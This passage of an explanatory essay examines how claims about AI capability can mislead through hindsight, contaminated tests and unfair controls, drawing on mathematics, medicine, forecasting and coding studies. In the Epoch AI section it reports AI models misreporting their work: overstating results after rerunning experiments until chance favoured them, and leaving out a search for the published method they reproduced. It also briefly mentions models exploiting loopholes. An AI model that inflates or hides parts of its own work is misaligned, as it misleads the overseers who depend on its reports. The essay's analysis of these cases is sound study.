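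Some people also get far more out of a model than Bean's participants did. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a model picked the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which findings to mention and can judge a list of suggestions, and they were working on prepared cases. The trial supports the claim that a model helps trained people with an organised case, but Bean and colleagues tested a different claim.

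### How to run a fair replay

The surest way to avoid hindsight is to test models on unsolved problems, as Carlini and colleagues did with unknown flaws and Bloom did with open conjectures. In medicine, though, researchers may wait years to learn the answer, so they can instead test models on old cases if they remove what they have learned since.

A fair replay gives the model only what people knew at the time. For a patient, that means the notes up to a date before anyone suspected the diagnosis, including the complaints that turned out not to matter. For a software bug, it means the whole program as it was before the repair, since giving the model only the faulty function removes the need to search for the bug.

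The organisers also need to mix in cases where there is nothing to find, such as repaired code or patients whose tests came back normal, without telling the model which are which. Showing that false alarms are rare takes many such cases. A model that raises a false alarm on one clean function in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of raising none in 3,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so it would take roughly 3,000 clean functions with no false alarms to be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. In code, somebody also has to check the alarms, because a supposedly clean function may contain a flaw that nobody has found.

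Someone who does not know the outcomes should write one prompt and use it for every case. The organisers should fix the number of attempts beforehand and count them all, and the graders should not know which model gave which answer. For medical chatbots, Hua and colleagues recommend starting from messages patients might really send, including misspellings and wrong guesses, and reporting the model's version, its instructions and the date. Tests of what the public can do with a chatbot need to include members of the public. Simulated patients are cheap, but Bean and colleagues found that they did better than real people and that their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

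To repeat Dogan's experiment this way, an engineer who had not followed the project would write the description from the documents that existed on its first day. The agent would produce several designs, and other engineers who did not know which one Google had come to favour would choose among them. If they chose well, the result would support the claim that an agent could have shortened the year of work much more strongly than the original post does.

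When a new model correctly answers a question that an earlier model was known for getting wrong, its developer may have trained it on that question. A fair retest would also include new questions of the same kind, written by someone who has not seen how either model answers them.

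## When the answer was already in the literature or the training data

A fair replay keeps the answer out of the prompt, but the model may still have learned it or be able to find it, because language models learn from a large part of the public web and many can search it while they work. Contamination means that a test's answer, or much of it, is in the model's training data or in sources the model can search.

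Contamination comes in degrees. A model may recite a solution from its training data, find one in an old paper that the person asking had never heard of, or combine published methods into a solution that nobody had written down. Adamczewski and Bloom put recitation at one end of a spectrum and recombination towards the other, and warn that it can be hard to tell where a given solution lies.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

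In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's website of Erdős problems and thought number 339 looked too easy to be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which pointed to a paper with the solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

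Sellke's post described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing, and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. Weil deleted the post.

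GPT-5 had looked up ten existing solutions, but describing the problems as "unsolved" made it sound as if GPT-5 had solved them itself.

Some critics drew an equally unsupported conclusion. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2025) took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier", and wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. But Sawhney had asked for a reference and ChatGPT supplied one, so the episode didn't test whether GPT-5 could prove anything new. It did show that the model could find papers that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed, which he called useful and impressive. By early 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature. Google's Gemini settled one by finding an offhand remark in a 1981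 paper, whose author had not realised that it answered Erdős's question.

### How to tell a new proof from a forgotten one

No search can prove that a solution is missing from the literature. Quanta Magazine reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price gave batches of Erdős problems to AI models. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. In early January, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

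Also in January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. Gemini had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Someone who heard only that Gemini had settled one of these "open" problems should have guessed that the solution was old, since 9 of the 13 solutions were.

A solution to a famous problem is much less likely to go unnoticed than a solution to an obscure one. Most mathematicians had believed the unit distance conjecture, so the counterexample that OpenAI's model produced in May 2026 was very unlikely to be in an old paper already. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Even so, a mathematician told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the literature contained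 very similar ideas that the proof had not credited.

The same complaint followed the ten results that OpenAI published in August. Since 1999, mathematicians had wondered whether every group, a mathematical description of symmetries, is "sofic", which roughly means that shuffles of a finite deck of cards can imitate it. OpenAI's model built a group that is not sofic. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

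Another result concerned how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof depended on an argument that Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, and accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) notes that this is one researcher's accusation and that no journal or integrity body has ruled on it. OpenAI did correct its claim that a decade had passed without progress.

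OpenAI had published a computer-checked Lean proof of each result. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that its ideas are new or that the right people got credit.

Recombining known ideas can still be real research. Any expert could have read both the 2016 and the 2019 paper, but for seven years nobody used them to build a non-sofic group. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Human mathematicians earn credit for such work. The dispute over sources bears on whether the model had a new idea, but it does not weaken the claim that the model proved a theorem nobody had proved.

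### The microbiologist's unpublished finding

In February 2025, Google introduced an "AI co-scientist", a group of AI agents that propose and rank research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had tested it on a question his team had already answered in unpublished work. The team wanted to know how the same pieces of DNA, which can move between bacteria, had ended up in many different species. The system's top suggestion matched the team's answer, that the pieces use tails taken from a range of viruses that infect bacteria. The BBC reported that the AI had solved in two days a problem that took the scientists a decade. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to his team's computers, and Google said it did not.

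The system did not need access to the team's computers to get most of the way to the answer. In 2023 the team had published a paper showing that these pieces of DNA steal virus tails in order to spread, and New Scientist reported that the system had been given this paper. The team then thought the DNA could use only the tails of viruses infecting the same cell. The team later discovered that the DNA could also pick up tails outside the cell, which explains how it reaches other species. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told New Scientist.

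The system recombined existing findings, and the last step was short. The people who chose the question and the background papers already knew the answer, so the test had the same weakness as asking a model again with hindsight. But no published paper contained the crucial step, and a wrong assumption had held the team back while it worked from the same 2023 findings. Penadés also said that the system's other four suggestions made sense, and that the lab had begun to study one it had never considered. The case supports the claim that the system can suggest a good hypothesis when an expert supplies the right papers, but not the claim that it did ten years of research in two days, because experiments took up much of the ten years.

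### Work that passes through an AI company's tools

Unpublished work may also reach a model through the people who use it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The model's proof shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite.

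Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing of their progress and had used the same method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof, telling Scientific American, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models" (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). A shared method is weak evidence of copying, because two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed it.

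It is harder to tell whether the model had trained on the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge put into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer whether it had trained on their sessions. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that OpenAI at first could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Outsiders cannot check whether the private drafts were used to train the model that produced the proof, and the newsletter says there is no evidence that they were.

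OpenAI says it began the project after hearing rumours that two of the seven prize problems had been solved. Even a rumour can suggest that a problem is now within reach and worth the computing cost. But OpenAI says it set its model to work on all the open prize problems, so the hint was limited.

### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Contamination makes it especially hard to measure how well AI can predict the future. The ideal test is to ask a model about future events and wait for the outcomes, but that can take months or years. Researchers therefore often run backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events whose outcomes the researchers already know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how those outcomes leak into the tests.

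The choice of test questions can give the answers away. Suppose researchers in 2025 use a question from 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. Some researchers write questions from old news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. On one set of news-based questions, simple programs that exploited such patterns got over 80% right.

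Search engines can also reveal outcomes despite a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions and limited Google to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one returned page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles had a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023.

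El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 questions for which the search had revealed the answer, a model given only pages without later information scored 0.242, barely better than always answering 50%. Given pages that leaked a lot, it scored 0.108, which made it look like a good forecaster. These questions were the worst cases, so the average effect on a backtest would be smaller.

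The outcome can also be in the training data, and telling a model to ignore it doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about events from before their training data ended, and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on these questions over questions about events after their training data ended. The rest remained, even though the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events. Fischhoff's students had the same trouble when they tried to answer as if they did not know how a war had ended.

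A small leak is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leak as a pull of the forecast towards the true outcome. If P is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome (1 or 0), and w is the strength of the pull, the model's answer is

(1 − w)P + wY

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the error shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size, and the squared error shrinks to (1 − w)² times its original size. Suppose the forecast would be 40% without the leak and the event happens, so the Brier score is 0.6² = 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 70% and cuts the score by three-quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

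Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leaks can give false positives. It compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended, and treats better scores on the older events as a sign of memorisation. They tested five leading models only on events that came at least 30 days after the training data ended, so the models could not have memorised any outcome. Four still did better on the earlier of these events. A model legitimately knows more about the situation just after its training than a year later, which produces the same pattern. This may also account for part of the gap that Li and colleagues attributed to leaks.

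A model's ordinary knowledge goes stale gradually, but its memorised outcomes stop at the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie therefore test for leaks by looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at that date, or by comparing the model with one whose training ended before any of the events. Both methods detected leaks that the researchers had planted in test models. Among leading models, the researchers found one sign of a leak, and no significant leak in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. The methods could miss a small leak, but a good backtest score can still be useful evidence even though the events are in the past.

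### A test of invention that two models had already seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that also used models with different training dates. Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

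Sol achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models suggested in their write-ups that they had done better. They had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced better numbers, which Fable 5 mentioned only in passing and Sol left out.

Two newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye believe memorisation explains most of its score. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Astra was much better than Sol at inventing methods.

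The contaminated runs were still informative because they tested whether a model could carry out a method it already knew. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments, and even Astra fell short of the published result. In this test, knowing the method was not enough to reproduce the result. But this was only one method on one task, so it doesn't show that models cannot invent others.

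### Remedies and what they miss

Questions about the future are the surest protection against leaked answers, since the outcomes have not happened yet. But researchers have to wait for those outcomes, and the models may be out of date by then. A model can also copy people's predictions. Since May 2023, users of the betting site Manifold Markets had been estimating the chance that AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that read their estimates could match human forecasters on that question without doing any forecasting.

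Testing a model on undiscovered software flaws, such as the one in OpenBSD, gives quicker results because developers can confirm a flaw within days. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in a program, so this kind of test cannot measure what share the model misses.

Using supposedly open mathematical problems guards against recitation only if nobody has already solved them. Bloom lowered the risk of a forgotten solution in FrontierMath Erdős by choosing mostly problems that had received a lot of attention. The models could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, which let them use known methods as a mathematician would. Even then, Adamczewski and Bloom say that a solution might contain no significant new idea.

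First Proof relies on unpublished solutions, which are hard to keep secret. Soon after the organisers published their first batch of problems, somebody found a partial solution to one of them in an internet archive. Martin Hairer, the mathematician who contributed the problem, had once posted the partial solution on a personal website and overlooked it. Contributors would also need to keep their solutions out of AI companies' products, even when they only want help polishing a proof.

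## Comparisons without a fair control

Hiding the answer from a model makes its test fair, but a comparative claim also needs a fair test of the other side, whether that is a doctor, a programmer or an older model. Researchers call this other side the control. It shows what would have happened without the new treatment or tool, so ideally that is the only difference between the two sides.

A historical control is a comparison group taken from past records instead of studied alongside the treated group. Jaana Dogan used one when she compared an hour with Claude Code to a year of her team's work, and that year included deciding what to build. Comparisons can also be unfair when both sides work at the same time. The people may lack their usual tools, the model may get a larger budget, or two models may run in different scaffolds. Users may also give AI only the tasks that suit it, then estimate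 from memory how much time it saved.

### Vitamin C and the old hospital files

In the 1970s the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron gave large doses of vitamin C to patients with terminal cancer, by drip for about ten days and then by mouth. He and Linus Pauling, a chemist who had won two Nobel prizes, compared 100 of these patients with 1,000 who had not received the vitamin (Cameron and Pauling, 1976, *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer*). For each treated patient, a doctor searched the hospital's files, mostly from the previous ten years, for ten patients of the same sex and similar age with the same kind of cancer. The treated patients lived about 200 days on average after doctors judged their cancer untreatable, and the controls about 50.

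The doctor who chose the controls did not know how long the treated patients had lived. This was a sensible precaution, but matching accounts only for the differences that someone thought to match. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* repeats a warning that anyone using historical controls comes close to assuming they already know everything that affects how patients respond.

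The problem with this study was the date from which Cameron and Pauling counted survival. William DeWys, a critic of the study, found that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal sooner after diagnosis than the controls (Cabanillas, 2010, *Vitamin C and Cancer*). Suppose two patients both die 300 days after diagnosis. If doctors declare one terminal on day 100 and the other on day 250, the first is counted as surviving 200 days and the second 50. For some controls, the starting date was their last admission for terminal care, which could fall a day or two before death.

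In *Supplemental ascorbate in the supportive treatment of cancer*, Cameron and Pauling (1978) also counted survival from each patient's first hospital visit for the cancer, and again reported a large advantage. An earlier starting date does not remove other differences between the groups, such as how doctors decided who would get the vitamin. A Japanese study, *Prolongation of survival times of terminal cancer patients* (1982), found average survival of 246 days on high doses and 43 days on low doses. It did not assign patients at random either, so its result could reflect the same error.

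Cameron had a practical reason for using old files. He wrote in *Vitamin C and Cancer: A Personal Perspective* that a lone surgeon in a small hospital would have needed a decade or more to find enough similar patients for a randomised trial. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, could find them sooner. In its first trial, *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (1979), the clinic randomly assigned 150 patients with advanced cancer to vitamin C or a similar-tasting placebo, and the survival curves nearly overlapped. Pauling objected that earlier chemotherapy had weakened the patients' immune systems. The clinic then tested vitamin C in 100 patients who had never had chemotherapy and again found no advantage (*High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients*, 1985).

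The Mayo patients took vitamin C only by mouth. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* points out that this produces much lower blood levels than a drip does, so the trials did not test quite the same treatment. Cabanillas concluded in 2010 that nobody yet knew whether vitamin C had a useful effect on tumours. The trials are strong evidence against the pills, and DeWys's finding discredits the original comparison whether or not the drip works.

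### How far historical controls exaggerate

Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982) looked for treatments that researchers had tested with both historical and randomised controls. According to a summary by the statistician Douglas Altman and a co-author, the trials with historical controls consistently gave more favourable results than the randomised trials of the same treatments.

Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, examined randomised trials in childhood cancer. Before such a trial begins, its planners estimate how well patients on the standard treatment will do. Moroz and colleagues reasoned that a study with historical controls would have used the same estimate as its baseline. In 34 of 47 comparisons, the actual control group did better than the planners had expected. New treatments had a median advantage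 of 2.0 percentage points over the actual control groups, compared with 6.5 points over the planners' expectations.

Patient care may have improved in the meantime, and earlier diagnosis can make patients appear to live longer even if it does not help them. The planners' expectations were as much as 34 points too low in one trial and 23 points too high in another, so subtracting a standard correction would not fix an individual comparison.

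Other reviews found less difference between good and bad designs. Colditz, Miller and Mosteller (1989), in *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy*, rated 113 medical reports from 1980 and found that the average gain from a new treatment was about the same in most designs, but larger in one kind of non-randomised trial, in which patients received the treatments in sequence. Howick and Mebius (2014), in *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox*, describe a 2011 review in which poorly randomised trials sometimes found larger effects than well randomised ones and sometimes smaller, with no significant difference on average. An AI claim that lacks a fair control may therefore be accurate, but the reader cannot tell how large any error is, and cannot always tell its direction.

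Randomisation works best when nobody can influence which group a case goes into. *Bias in Treatment Assignment in Controlled Clinical Trials* checked 145 papers on heart attacks for significant differences between the groups in factors that affect a patient's chances. It found at least one in 58.1% of the studies that did not randomise, 26.7% of the randomised studies where doctors might have known the next patient's assignment, and 14.0% of those where they could not have known. A programmer who knows that the next task must be done without AI could likewise pick an easy one.

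### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a fair control, run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

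Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Given a detailed description of the study, economics experts predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Measured completion time rose by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the developers' estimate after the study implies about 1 hour 36 minutes.

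The 19% comes from the developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task, so their task-by-task records contradicted their overall impression. If people can be this wrong about work they have just finished, an unsupported claim that AI saves someone ten hours a week is weak evidence of the time saved.

The trial does not show that AI made programmers in general slower, even in early 2025. These developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict standards, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. An earlier trial with a control group, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with an AI assistant were 56% faster, but models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. The two trials covered different tasks, so both results can be right for the work they measured.

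### The tasks that developers held back

The 19% slowdown still quoted as a fact about AI coding tools was measured with models from about two years ago. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

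METR called its result unreliable. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

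Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Doing all ten takes 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero. Randomising the other nine tasks would not correct this, because the developer had already excluded the long one.

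METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit of AI. It also thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in early 2025, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. It started from an overall speed-up of 6% and reached about 20% by deliberately choosing assumptions that favoured large gains.

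Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to say how long the task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI, a difference that measuring only time would miss. Developers who had come to rely on AI might also be slower without it than they used to be, which would exaggerate AI's benefit.

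Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they again rely on self-reports. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast, which would mean 67% less time per task. Respondents estimated a smaller gain in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated that AI already made their work 1.3 times as valuable, yet METR's trial from that period found a slowdown. Both findings could be right, because the two groups did different work and value is not the same as speed. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

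The gap between the survey and the second experiment is probably partly real, since the experiment missed the keenest users and models improved in the meantime, and probably partly the same misjudgement as in 2025. Neither study can show how much of the gap each explains.

### One model, two scores

Comparisons between AI models can go wrong even when a computer does all the measuring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

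| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

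Both scores are defensible. Someone comparing models from several companies needs the 62.7%, because the other models were tested under the same conditions. A business deciding whether to use Astra may care more about the 99.9%, since any developer can switch on the features that produced it. But it is a mistake to compare one model's score from one setup with another model's score from the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* placed the 99.9% beside 7.8% for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and explained in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's own scaffold. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. TNW admitted that its own launch story had repeated the comparison without the caveat.

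With the scaffold held constant, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a very large improvement. Dismissing Astra's progress because of the scaffold would be a worse mistake than OpenAI's. The standard scaffold may also understate what older models could have done. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a scaffold built by Nvidia. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%, so whether AI can play these games no longer depends on the dispute over Astra's score.

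ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Leaving out people who never finished made the baseline harder for the AI to beat. In the Provider Adapter, Astra still used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. A third scaffold let Astra write and run its own programs. ARC Prize warned that this was no longer the same test, because the people had played without a code interpreter or scratch pad.

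Costs are even harder to compare. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. If the human cost included only the energy a brain uses, at the price of electricity, it would be less than a tenth of a cent per game. Someone could defend almost any claim that AI is cheaper or more expensive than a person by choosing between those figures.

### AI against doctors

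In medicine, the way researchers choose patients can decide the result of a comparison in advance. The Boston children's study collected patients whose cases specialists had failed to solve. The specialists' success rate on those patients was zero by definition, so anything the model found would look like a win over doctors. It would be just as unfair to compare doctors with a chatbot only on patients the chatbot had misdiagnosed, because the doctors would almost certainly look better.

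Shyr and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT-4o with past clinical review has a similar weakness, because the review was a historical control. The doctors may have had less published research to draw on than the model did, and the patients were still looking for answers partly because earlier doctors had not found them.

Even when doctors and a model work on the same cases at the same time, the result depends on the conditions. To interpret DeepRare's ten-point lead over physicians, a reader needs to know how long the physicians had, whether they could look things up, and whether they specialised in the diseases involved. Doctors normally examine patients, order tests and ask colleagues. They can do none of this with a written case, and whoever wrote it has already done some of the diagnostic work for the model.

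The RaDaR trial was fairer because it randomly assigned physicians to search the internet, as doctors do in practice, with or without the model. It tested whether RaDaR helps a doctor who already has a search engine, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know than whether RaDaR beats a doctor working alone. Bean and colleagues also let their control group use any source they liked, and the people using chatbots did no better than that group.

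Past results can help check such studies. Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, suggest comparing a trial's control group with earlier patients. If the controls did much worse than expected, a significant advantage for the new treatment is probably a fluke. Likewise, if doctors in an AI study score far lower than doctors usually do on similar cases, the AI's lead may come from the conditions under which the doctors worked.

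Most published comparisons between AI and people leave out the details needed to judge whether they are fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 tests of AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those 49, one stated a time limit and another stated the screen resolution. The same people might do far better with ten minutes per image than with ten seconds, so a claim that a model is "above human level" means little without the time limit.

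Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, developers who compare a model with people should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one was inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details about their tests, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

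A company could complete the checklist truthfully by reporting that it compared its model with five tired students who had no internet access. The comparison would still be unfair, but readers would at least know whom the model had beaten.

### When a rough comparison is good enough

Some differences are too large for any plausible flaw in the comparison to explain. Peto and Pike write that historical controls may be enough if a new treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. Doctors have accepted a few treatments on such evidence. Similarly, a randomised trial isn't needed to establish that a chatbot can produce a thousand words faster than a person can type them, though its speed doesn't show how good the words are.

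A difference is convincing only if it is larger than the flaw in the comparison could produce. Vitamin C appeared to make patients live four times as long, but starting the clock at different points in an illness can easily produce a fourfold difference. Dogan's ratio of a year to an hour is far larger, but the time her team spent choosing between designs could account for nearly all of it. In Moroz and colleagues' trials, the planners' expectations were never more than 34 percentage points too low, so it would be hard to attribute a new treatment's 60-point improvement over past results to the same error.

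When OpenAI's model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, the historical control was about 80 years of work by mathematicians. The model had help they lacked, including a much larger literature than the early ones could read. But specialists in 2026 had access to the same literature and had not found a counterexample, so the claim that the model did something they had not done needs no further control. Showing that it is a better mathematician than they are would require giving the model and the specialists the same problems and comparable time.

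## What medicine lets a single case prove

Specialists could check the unit distance counterexample themselves, so nobody needed a control group to accept it. Doctors can rarely check a single case this way. A patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it, so evidence-based medicine, the movement to base care on systematic research, ranks studies by how well they rule this out. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes the usual order, with reviews that combine randomised trials at the top and anecdotes near the bottom.

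The Dutch epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, accepted this ranking for deciding whether a treatment or test works, but argued that case reports have other uses. In 1999, doctors recognised an outbreak of West Nile encephalitis in New York after somebody noticed a few sick people and crows. Researchers developed Viagra after noticing a side effect of a blood-pressure medicine. A trial could not have come first in either case, because nobody knew what to test.

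Doctors also learn about many drug harms this way. Rawlins notes in *Case reports* that the first sign that thalidomide caused birth defects came in a letter to *The Lancet*. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced the discovery of 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote.

Because all 18 of those reactions were real, they show that an anecdote usually comes first when a drug does serious harm, but not how often an anecdote about a drug is right. Vandenbroucke similarly says that case reports have high sensitivity for detecting something new but may have lower specificity for medical decisions. Collections of surprising AI behaviour have a similar use, because somebody has to notice that a model exploits loopholes before anyone can count how often it does.

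### How first reports held up

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, searched four leading medical journals from 1963 and picked out 52 reports that each seemed to be the first of a suspected drug reaction. Five were planned studies and 47 were anecdotes. Venning sorted the anecdotes by how convincing they had been at the time, then searched textbooks, databases and government files for later confirmation of the doubtful ones.

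| Evidence in the original report | Reports | Accepted as correct 18 years later |
|---|---|---|
| The cause was obvious, as when a patient collapsed straight after receiving the drug | 14 | 14 |
| There was a good argument, as when the reaction returned with a second dose | 14 | 14 |
| Neither | 19 | 7 |
| All anecdotes | 47 | 35 |

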